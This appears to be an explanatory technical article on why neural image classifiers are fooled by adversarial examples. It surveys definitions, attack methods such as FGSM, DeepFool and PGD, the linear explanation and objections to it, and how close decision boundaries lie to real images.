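# Why image classifiers are easily fooled by adversarial examples: how attacks cross decision boundaries in pixel space and latent space

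## What is an adversarial example, and what has to be explained?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Most are now neural networks, which learn the task from labelled photographs. An adversarial example is an input built to make the classifier go wrong, usually a real photograph plus a change too slight for a person to notice. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network (a WideResNet-28-10) classifies 94.78% of the test photographs correctly. If an attacker may shift every colour value by up to about 3% of its range, the network's accuracy falls to 0%. Both figures come from *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026).

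The second figure is the network's robust accuracy, the share of test images that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated limit. Unless it is already 0%, this figure generally overstates the network's robustness, because nobody can check every permitted change and a better attack may be found later.

### Images as points, classes as regions

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so its list has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries. If we treat each entry as a coordinate, the image is one point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, called pixel space or input space. Every possible image of that size lies in a cube with sides of length 1 if the values run from 0 to 1.

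A classifier divides the cube into regions, one for each class. For an image x the network computes a raw score for every class, its logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. (A further step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. People usually read these as the network's confidence.) Where the regions of two classes i and j meet, their logits tie for the highest place, and the points at which this happens form the decision boundary:

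F(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x) = 0

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a "cat" logit of 9 and a "dog" logit of 4. Then F, the cat logit minus the dog logit, is 5. To make the network output "dog", an attacker has to change the image until F falls below 0, while keeping every other class's logit below the dog logit.

The network computes many layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, between the pixels and the logits. The activations at any one layer are also coordinates, so the same photograph is also a point in a latent space. "Latent space" can also refer to the space of codes, the lists of random numbers that a network called a generator turns into images.

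A norm measures the size of a change to an image. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any one coordinate. A perturbation budget, written ε, sets the maximum size of the change in a chosen norm. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. An ordinary image file stores the brightness of each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets an attacker move each value by at most eight levels. For example, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

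An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by the full eight levels moves the point an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, while two points picked at random in the cube are typically about 22.6 apart. The budget is therefore modest under both norms. Changing every pixel by eight levels gives the same ℓ∞ distance as changing just one by that amount, but the ℓ2 distance grows with each additional pixel changed.

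An attack is untargeted if any wrong class counts as success, and targeted if the classifier must output a particular wrong class, such as "dog".

### Wrong compared with what?

The phrase "go wrong" is ambiguous. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of an adversarial example in use, which differ in what they compare the classifier's new output with. Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one, h the classifier, and c the true label, which for photographs means the label that people would give.

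- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The output has changed, whatever the truth may be.
- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The output is false of the altered image.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The output differs from the true label of the original.

A handwritten digit shows how these can come apart. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, took a "3" from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale digits, and changed 20 pixels so that people read it as a "5". Suppose a classifier labelled the original correctly. Whether the altered digit counts as adversarial then depends on the definition and on the new output:

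| Output for the altered digit | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3" | no | yes | no |
| "5" | yes | no | yes |
| "8" | yes | yes | yes |

Two of the three definitions count a switch to "5" as a successful attack, even though people also read the image as a 5, and they count a classifier that wrongly stays at "3" as robust. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it is the only one of the three under which a perfect classifier never has adversarial examples.

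*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) reaches a similar view by comparing the two. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a decision, such as a salary €5,000 higher for a rejected loan applicant. Finding one is the same mathematical problem as finding an adversarial example, since both involve finding a nearby input with a different output. The difference is that an adversarial example must also be misclassified. A system that approves a loan because the applicant has a higher salary has made no mistake, but one that approves it because the applicant listed two extra pets has made one.

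In practice the definitions mostly agree. They coincide when the classifier labels the original correctly and the change is too small to alter the true label. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) consider both conditions close enough to true for accurate networks and small changes. Robust accuracy also relies on these conditions. It follows the corrupted-instance definition because the original label is the one recorded.

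The second condition does fail at large budgets. Tramèr and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct output on 87% of test digits under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On digits they altered by hand within that limit, the classifier agreed with people only 12% of the time, because people had changed their answers and the classifier had not. But 0.4 is 102 brightness levels, far more than the eight usual for CIFAR-10. At eight levels, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. Their human study was small and used attacks on an unusually robust network. Earlier work they cite found that attacks on robust networks mislead people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Changed labels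 are therefore unlikely to explain much of the failure of an ordinary network like the one with 0% robust accuracy.

### Images with no original

The attacks described so far start from a real image. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines an "unrestricted" adversarial example as any image that people can label and that the classifier labels differently. This definition requires no original image and sets no limit on the size of a perturbation, so perturbed photographs become a special case. To make such images, Song and colleagues set a generator to produce digits of a chosen class and searched its latent space for codes whose images the classifier got wrong.

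This freedom means that the true label is no longer known in advance. A cat photograph with a few brightness levels of change is still a cat, but a generated "1" may not look like a 1 to anybody. Song and colleagues therefore had five paid workers vote on each image. In one experiment, all the generated digits made the classifier err, and the workers accepted 88.8% of them as the intended digit, but only 57.3% of the 1s. Without the vote, the rejected 1s would have counted as successful attacks. The classifier in that experiment also had a guarantee against small changes, which the result does not refute because the guarantee covers only images close to real ones.

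### The discovery

Attacks on learning systems are older than deep learning; Freiesleben traces work on simpler models back to at least 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues started the present field in 2013 with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image and a wrong class, and looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make the network output that class. They used an optimisation routine to find approximate answers, and it succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. The paper shows a random selection of altered pictures, all of which AlexNet, then a leading photograph classifier, labelled "ostrich". The average change over 64 such pictures was 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, or less than two brightness levels.

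This was strange because the networks did well on photographs they had never processed before, and researchers had assumed that such networks would also handle images very close to each photograph. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs sit in "pockets" of very low probability, which would be near every test image and yet almost never turn up in a test set. They compared these inputs to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line although a number drawn at random is almost never rational. They offered this as a possibility and said that they did not know how common such inputs are. The measurements by Salvatore and colleagues suggest instead that every class has a region large enough to come close to any image. Others blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens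 and Szegedy, 2014) reported that view a year later and argued that the networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly.

### The facts to be explained

The changes can be smaller than one brightness level in an ordinary image file. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked four undefended networks on 64 × 64 pixel food photographs, and recorded how much distortion was enough to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. That distortion converts to a typical (root-mean-square) change per value of between about half a brightness level and just under one, depending on the network. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that a sensible classifier should ignore differences this small because the file format discards them.

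To a person, the changes look like noise and have no visible connection with the new class. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, for which one can calculate the most damaging ℓ∞ change exactly. The pattern of changes resembled neither a 3 nor a 7. Changing each pixel by at most 0.25, which is visible but leaves the digits legible, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

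Yet random noise of the same size has almost no effect. One of Szegedy and colleagues' small digit networks misclassified 2% of ordinary test images. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 raised this to 2.2%, while deliberately chosen changes of nearly the same size raised it to 100%. In another comparison, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly. The effect therefore depends on the direction in which the point moves, and random noise has, on average, no component along any direction fixed in advance.

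Networks often make these errors with high confidence. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an MNIST network with a budget of 0.25, it misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A similar network misclassified 87.15% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels. An image that had only just crossed a boundary would have nearly equal logits for the two classes, so these images must have gone well past it.

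An attacker can also choose which wrong class the classifier outputs. These targeted attacks need somewhat larger changes than untargeted ones, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues examined every pair of starting and target classes in their data and found none for which an attack was infeasible in practice. It is as if every image lay near a border with every other class, even classes it looks nothing like.

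An explanation must also cover two effects that accidents of a single training run could not produce. The first is transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one network also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. Digits altered just enough to defeat the first network raised the second network's error rate only to 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the same changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of that size. The second effect is that some changes work across images. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, describe "universal" perturbations, each of which misleads a given network on almost any image.

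Several network designs share this weakness. The four that failed on the food photographs were three convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and a classifier built on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks transferred from one convolutional network to another left the second with 9.02% accuracy. Attacks also transferred in both directions between convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) extends the finding to the newer state-space models and to networks trained to resist attacks, though its images come from broader transformations rather than faint pixel noise. An explanation that depends on the details of one architecture will therefore not cover most cases.

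## How does an attack carry an image across the boundary in pixel space?

An attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate which way to move an image by using the gradient of a score difference F, such as the cat logit minus the dog logit. This gradient, written ∇F(x), lists the rate at which F changes as each pixel value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, produces the whole list in one forward and one backward pass through the network. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the photograph, rather than changing the weights as training does.

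### The distance to the boundary

The calculation is exact for a linear classifier, so it helps to start there. Let F(x) = w · x + b, where w is a list of weights, one for each pixel value, and b is a constant. Adding a change r to the image changes the score by w · r. The boundary is flat, and w points at right angles to it, so w gives the direction of the boundary normal. Among all changes of the same ℓ2 length, the one that points straight along the normal changes the score most, by ‖w‖₂ for each unit of distance. An image with score F(x) therefore lies |F(x)|/‖w‖₂ from the boundary, and the shortest change that takes it there is

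r = −F(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

A neural network is not linear, but over a short enough distance F(x + r) is close to F(x) + ∇F(x) · r. Putting the gradient in place of w gives a local estimate:

ℓ2 distance ≈ |F(x)| / ‖∇F(x)‖₂

The ℓ∞ norm leads to a different step. Since moving every pixel value by ε costs no more than moving one, the best plan is to move them all by the full ε, down where the gradient entry is positive and up where it is negative. Each value then lowers F by ε times the size of its entry. The total is ε‖∇F(x)‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and so

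ℓ∞ distance ≈ |F(x)| / ‖∇F(x)‖₁

Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has F = 0.5 and all 3,072 gradient entries have size 0.01. The gradient's ℓ2 norm is about 0.55, so the boundary is 0.90 away in the ℓ2 norm. Its ℓ1 norm is 30.72, so the boundary is 0.016 away in the ℓ∞ norm, or about four brightness levels. Both distances correspond to the same altered image here. When the gradient entries differ in size, the ℓ2 step changes the most sensitive pixels most, while the ℓ∞ step changes every pixel by the same amount.

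An image can thus be close to the boundary because its score difference is small or because its gradient is large. High confidence alone does not protect an image. Multiplying every logit by ten would push the softmax confidence towards 100%, but both distances would stay the same because F and its gradient would grow by the same factor.

### DeepFool: repeating the estimate

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turned the estimate into an attack. At the current image, the algorithm uses the logit gap and its gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary with every other class, then takes the step r towards the nearest boundary. Because the network is not linear, the image usually lands a little off the true boundary, so the algorithm computes new gradients and steps again until the prediction changes. Newton's method finds the root of a curve in the same way, by following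 successive tangents. The steps tend to end almost exactly on the boundary, so the algorithm finally enlarges the total change by 2% to put the image on the other side.

The nearest boundary can belong to a class other than the runner-up. Suppose the logits are 9 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 2 for "truck". The gap to "dog" is 5 and the gap to "truck" is 7. If the gradients of these gaps have lengths 2 and 7, the "dog" boundary is 2.5 away and the "truck" boundary is only 1 away. An untargeted attack would therefore change the label to "truck". A targeted attack uses only the boundary with its target class. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) works through an example in which a handwritten 4 has to be classified as a 3.

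DeepFool typically needed fewer than three steps. On a CIFAR-10 network with 11.5% test error, the ℓ2 length of the change averaged 2.3% of the image's. The optimisation routine of Szegedy and colleagues gave 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with about one second for DeepFool. On GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier of the time, DeepFool's average was 0.19%. The algorithm is greedy and may miss the shortest route, so these numbers are upper limits on the distance to the boundary. The close agreement between two rather different searches on CIFAR-10 suggests that they are close to the true distances.

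### The fast gradient sign method and the linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed a cheaper attack a year before DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

L is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. It is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. With two classes, raising L is the same as lowering F, so this is the ℓ∞ step derived above. But here the attacker takes it once, at the full budget, without estimating where the boundary is. Many images therefore end up well past the boundary, which is consistent with the network's high confidence in its errors.

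One tiny step can be enough. Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's prediction for a photograph with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to a single brightness level after the network rescales the image. But the method is a poor way to measure the distance to the boundary. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues raised ε until the method fooled a network on 90% of images, its changes were about five times as long as DeepFool's on the CIFAR-10 network above and about 25 times as long on GoogLeNet. Part of that gap arose because the comparison used one ε for all images and measured ℓ∞ changes in the ℓ2 norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, the method's changes on the CIFAR-10 network were three times as large as DeepFool's.

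In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues presented the success of such a crude method as evidence for their linear explanation of adversarial examples. If a linear score has n weights of average size m, changing every pixel by ε, each with the right sign, shifts the score by εmn. The shift therefore grows with n even when the permitted change per pixel stays the same.

With 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and the usual budget of 8/255, changing one pixel value can shift the score by only 0.00031. If all the changes push the score the same way, the total shift is about 0.96. If their signs are random, most of the shifts cancel and the total is typically about 0.017, which is smaller by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. An image with a score of 0.5 would cross the boundary in the first case and hardly move in the second.

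A 224 × 224-pixel photograph, a common input size for large classifiers, has 150,528 values. With weights of the same size, the aligned shift becomes 47 and the random one 0.12, a ratio of 388. On this account, an attack on a large image hides a big change in many small ones. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to "accidental steganography" (steganography is hiding a message inside something innocent). They argued that deep networks are vulnerable to such attacks because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train.

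### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, made three objections.

They first found the formal argument unconvincing. The shift w · η caused by a perturbation η grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score w · x, if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The ratio of the two, which determines whether the image crosses the boundary, then stays the same. To test this, they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier (a support vector machine) at each size to separate 3s from 7s. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is a typical change of 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, so the attack was no easier with 51 times as many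 dimensions.

The second objection was that some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin made images of 100 × 100 pixels. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Moving an image from the black class along the normal turned its right half grey at the boundary and white beyond it, which a person would also call a change of class. Although the classifier was linear and the images had 10,000 dimensions, crossing the boundary required changing half the picture by half the brightness range.

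Third, Tanay and Griffin argued that when linear classifiers do fail, they fail differently from deep networks. The changes that fool a linear classifier on 3s and 7s are easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that their pattern resembled neither digit, but Tanay and Griffin compared the classifier's weights with the average 3 minus the average 7 and found a clear likeness. The changes that fool GoogLeNet are invisible in the image and look like fine-grained noise, so an explanation of the linear classifier's failures does not automatically apply to GoogLeNet's.

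Tanay and Griffin admit that the toy images are artificial, but one counterexample refutes the claim that linearity plus many dimensions always produces adversarial examples. (Their alternative explanation, that the boundary tilts until it lies close to the data, depends on where realistic images lie and is discussed in a later section.) The resizing test is harder to interpret because its outcome depends on how the weights change as images grow.

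Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues worked this out for networks in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). Training normally starts with random weights whose size falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to a neuron, which keeps signals about the same size from layer to layer. The worst-case shift then grows as n/√n = √n, more slowly than Goodfellow and colleagues had said but still without limit. In the example above, the large photograph has 49 times as many values as the small one, so its weights would be seven times smaller, about 0.0014. The aligned shift would then be 6.7 instead of 47, and the random shift would be 0.017, the same as for the small image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √n rule for several common kinds of untrained network, but not for those with "residual" connections, which skip layers.

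They then checked whether the rule still holds after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 × 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a network at each size. Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size, but vulnerability rose with √n. Copied pixels add no information, so the growth must come from the classifier, not the images. Strong adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, removed this growth.

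This also suggests why Tanay and Griffin saw no growth. If a linear classifier spreads each old weight over the pixels that replace it, its weights fall as 1/n and the aligned shift stays constant. Their classifier behaved as if it had done so. Ordinary networks start with much larger weights than that, and ordinary training does not shrink them enough.

Networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with 0, consist of many exactly linear pieces. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) computed every piece on the straight line from an image to its fast-gradient-sign version. The line crossed many pieces, whereas the linear explanation, taken literally, puts both ends on the same piece. For an ordinary MNIST network, the line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces as a line of the same length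 in a random direction. The gradients along the way differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average. Robustly trained networks had up to five times fewer pieces, which fits poorly with the idea that networks are fragile because they are too linear.

Yet the first gradient remains a good guide over very short distances. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, at a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, the average size of the gradient almost determined how vulnerable a CIFAR-10 network was, whichever of several training methods they used. The two findings can both hold because a budget of 0.5% is little more than one brightness level, and the fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the gradient entries, so the entries can change a good deal in size without changing the step.

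The linear explanation holds up only in its account of alignment. Small pixel changes add up to a large change in the score when they align with the gradient, and random noise is harmless because its effects mostly cancel out. Alignment doesn't determine how large the gradient is compared with the score, or explain why the damaging pattern looks meaningless to people. Both depend on what the network has learned.

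### Projected gradient descent: many small steps

If the gradient changes along the way, an attacker does better to keep measuring it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the method in detail, and it has since become a standard test of robustness. Each step has the form

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

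xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which brings the image back to the nearest point within the budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, the projection clips each value to within the budget of its original value. Suppose a pixel value starts at 120, the budget is eight levels and the step is two. Four upward steps take it to 128. A fifth would take it to 130, and the projection puts it back to 128. If the gradient entry later changes sign, the value can come down again. PGD is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. With a single step of size ε from the original image, PGD becomes the fast gradient sign method.

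Attackers often run the attack several times from random points within the budget, in case one run gets stuck. Mądry and colleagues used this method to explore the area around a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, with 100,000 random starts for each. In every run, the loss rose quickly and then levelled off, and the final values were very similar. The end points, however, were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the changes that led to them were nearly at right angles to one another. Each image could therefore be attacked about equally well by a great many changes in different directions. Some of the successful changes even pointed against the gradient at the original image. The linear explanation can't account for these, because they would have moved a truly linear score away from misclassification.

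### What happens along the path

Robust accuracy records only whether an attack succeeded. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded the whole path. The images came from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Durgule trained three copies of a small network with two convolutional layers: one in the ordinary way, and two adversarially, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1. For each network, Durgule took 3,000 images that it classified correctly and ran 20 PGD steps from one random start, with a budget of 0.1 and a step of a quarter of that. A separate and stronger test, with three random starts per image, gave the accuracies:

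| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The ordinary network's loss rose sharply, and its failures were concentrated at the first step. A step of 0.025 is about six brightness levels, so one small change in the right direction was enough to make the network misclassify many images. The losses of the two adversarially trained networks rose slowly and ended at nearly the same average, 0.388 and 0.440. The network trained at 0.1 failed at various steps along the path, while the one trained at 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20 steps.

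Durgule also measured how steady the attack's direction was by taking the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps. A value of 1 means the direction has not changed, and 0 means the two directions are at right angles. In the ordinary network, the similarity was moderate at first and then declined, so the gradient kept changing direction during the attack. At the first step, the similarity averaged 0.758 in the network trained at 0.1, but only 0.198 in the one trained at 0.2, where it rose later.

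Durgule concludes that the shape of the path does not measure robustness, because two networks with similar loss curves differed in robust accuracy by nearly 60 percentage points. But that comparison mixes two attack budgets. The 60-point gap appears at 0.2, while the loss curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the networks are only 2.3 points apart and similar curves are expected. At 0.1, the networks also cannot differ much in when images fail, since even under the stronger test about 85% of the correctly classified images survived on one network and 89% on the other. The gradient result is better supported. Two networks that resist an attack of 0.1 about equally well had very different gradient similarities, so a steady gradient is neither necessary for robustness nor a sign of weakness. These results all come from one small network design and one set of simple pictures.

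Successful attacks are also short on larger models. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended ResNet-50, a widely used photograph classifier, with a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255. The median image needed three steps to cross the boundary. For images scaled from 0 to 1, each step is one brightness level, so half of the photographs crossed with no pixel value changed by more than three levels.

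Doldo and colleagues also tested twelve networks built to resist attack, on photographs and on small images. When the attack succeeded, it was again quick, taking a median of two or three steps on every network. Robust training reduced the number of images the attack could push across the boundary far more than it lengthened the typical crossing. A few images took much longer, and some needed thousands of steps.

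The failed attacks often ended in a loop. If the boundary lies just outside the budget, each step overshoots the limit and the projection brings the image back. The image can then alternate between two points at the edge of the budget, one on either side of the best point it could reach. PGD with a fixed step size depends only on the image's current position, so an image that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same steps forever. On a robust version of ConvNeXt-L, a large photograph classifier, the median failed attack entered a loop within 82 steps. Two of the twelve networks rarely produced loops within 1,000 steps. An attack that loops will never succeed from that starting point, but a different start or method may still cross the boundary.

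The crossing can also be broken down by region of the image. Many modern classifiers divide the image into a coarse grid at their last stage, average the activations over the grid and apply a linear layer to the average. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, points out that the logits of such a network are exactly the average of each cell's local logits, and suggests using these to find the local changes that drive an attack. The score difference F is therefore also an average of local values, so an attack can succeed while most cells still favour the right class. On a 7 × 7 grid where every cell starts with a local F of 5, pushing 20 of the 49 cells down to −9 brings the average to −0.7, and the prediction changes. But each cell draws on a wide area of the image that overlaps with those of other cells, and in vision transformers on the whole image, so the pixels that changed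 may lie some way from the cells whose local F became negative.

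## How close is the boundary to a real image, and how much of pixel space does each class take up?

An attack measures the distance to the boundary in one direction. Random noise gives another estimate, because the distance affects how often a network misclassifies noisy copies of an image.

### Estimating the distance from errors in noise

Suppose we add Gaussian noise to a photograph, shifting each pixel value by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ, and the network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies. If the boundary is flat, σ and μ are enough to work out how far away it is. Only the part of the noise that points along the boundary normal can take the image across. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. It exceeds the distance d with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard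 normal variable falls below t. Setting this equal to μ gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 0.23 away, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The number of pixels affects only the length of the noise, which is about σ√n for an image with n values. That length is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and 39 for a photograph with 150,528. The nearest error is therefore 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy for the CIFAR-10 image and 167 times closer for the photograph.

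Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this formula to argue that adversarial examples are about as close as we should expect, given how often networks err in noise. They tested networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance they found was close to the formula's prediction. The prediction was least accurate for an adversarially trained network, whose boundaries were further away than its errors in noise implied.

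In one example, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph (σ = 0.08) as "miniature poodle". The formula puts the poodle boundary at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph, and a targeted attack found an image classified as a poodle at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found an image classified as "indri" (a kind of lemur) only 0.024 away. A low rate of errors towards one class therefore doesn't limit how close another class may be.

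The same formula gives a limit that holds for boundaries of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if the network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This limit applies only to the noisy copies, so Ford and colleagues had to rely on measurements for the clean photograph. On the five networks they examined, the measured distances from noisy copies were already close to the limit, so the boundaries can be moved much further from noisy images only by reducing the networks' error rates in noise.

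Low error on noisy images is hard to achieve. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15, it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Their argument does not explain why the boundary lies where it does, since the errors in noise and the adversarial examples both follow from its position.

### Networks that withstand noise but not attacks

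Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, compared attacks with random noise on the same images. They trained 45 small networks, one for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. Their attack moved the image in a straight line along the initial gradient until the label changed. The average ℓ2 length of this move on test images ranged from 0.35 for the cat-dog network to 1.47 for the car-horse network. For each image on which the attack succeeded, they then tried 2,000 random changes at each of several multiples of the attack's length.

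The journal version, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), adds other image datasets. The table gives the share of attackable test images for which at least one of the random changes altered the label. For the three smaller datasets, this share is the median over several pairs of classes.

| Length of noise relative to the attack | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | German traffic signs | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
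|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | not tested |
| 5 times | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% | not tested |
| 10 times | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% | 2.5% |

Most images survived 2,000 random changes, each five times the size of an attack that defeated them. Sutton and colleagues trace this to a small gap between typical images and the boundary. In high dimensions, so little of the random noise points directly towards the boundary that it rarely crosses even a narrow gap, and so doesn't reveal the weakness. When they modelled two classes with no gap between them, random noise caused many errors regardless of the number of dimensions.

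Still, the networks failed in noise far more often than a single flat boundary would allow. For a flat boundary, Sutton and colleagues proved that a random change of length δ crosses a distance ε with a probability of at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

With δ ten times ε and n = 3,072, this probability is less than one in ten million. Noise should almost never have succeeded in 2,000 tries, but it did on about 40% of the CIFAR-10 images. Either the boundary was closer than the attack's estimate or it was not flat.

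Results for two of their pictures suggest that a weak attack is much of the explanation. The attack on a photograph of a cat was 1.94 long. Of 2,000 random changes ten times that length, 83 (4.15%) altered the label. Ford and colleagues' formula turns that rate into a distance of 0.61, less than a third of the attack's length. For an aeroplane, 4 of the 2,000 changes altered the label, which implies a distance of 0.20, compared with an attack length of 0.39. An attack that follows only the first gradient easily misses the shortest path across the boundary. Random noise is therefore a poor way to find an adversarial example, but the classifier's error rate under noise with a large σ can still help estimate how close one is.

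Ford and colleagues found that training with noise moved the boundary away from images, though less than adversarial training did. Sutton and colleagues concluded that it hardly reduced the share of attackable images and lowered accuracy a lot. Both findings can be true, because Sutton and colleagues counted an image as attackable if any change up to a length of 5 fooled the network, so the boundary could move a long way without altering the count. For birds and cats, the heaviest noise they used in training raised the average attack length from 0.37 to 1.05, while test accuracy fell from 85.2% to 76.4%. For some other pairs, the attack length did not increase.

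### Fifty short ways to the boundary

The nearest crossing could be a rare exception, with the boundary far away in all other directions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* by looking for many crossings around the same image. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and two ResNet-50 models, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. Both models classified all 100 images correctly.

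For each image, an optimiser searched for the smallest change, measured in ℓ2 distance, that would make the network misclassify it. It then repeated the search, requiring each new change to be orthogonal to all the previous ones. Every altered image had to stay within the permitted range of pixel values. The search was limited to 50 directions per image, and it reached that limit for every image.

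The table shows how many of the 100 images had a crossing within a given distance, along the first direction found and along the tenth. (The paper reports these as falls in accuracy from the networks' overall scores of 95.25% and 90.83%, converted here into counts.)

| ℓ2 distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
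| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A change of length 0.25 spread over 3,072 values typically alters each value by about one brightness level. On the ordinary network, a change of this size could move nearly every image across the boundary, and could do so in ten unrelated directions for most images. The changes were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction, while on the adversarially trained network they became noticeable at about the twentieth.

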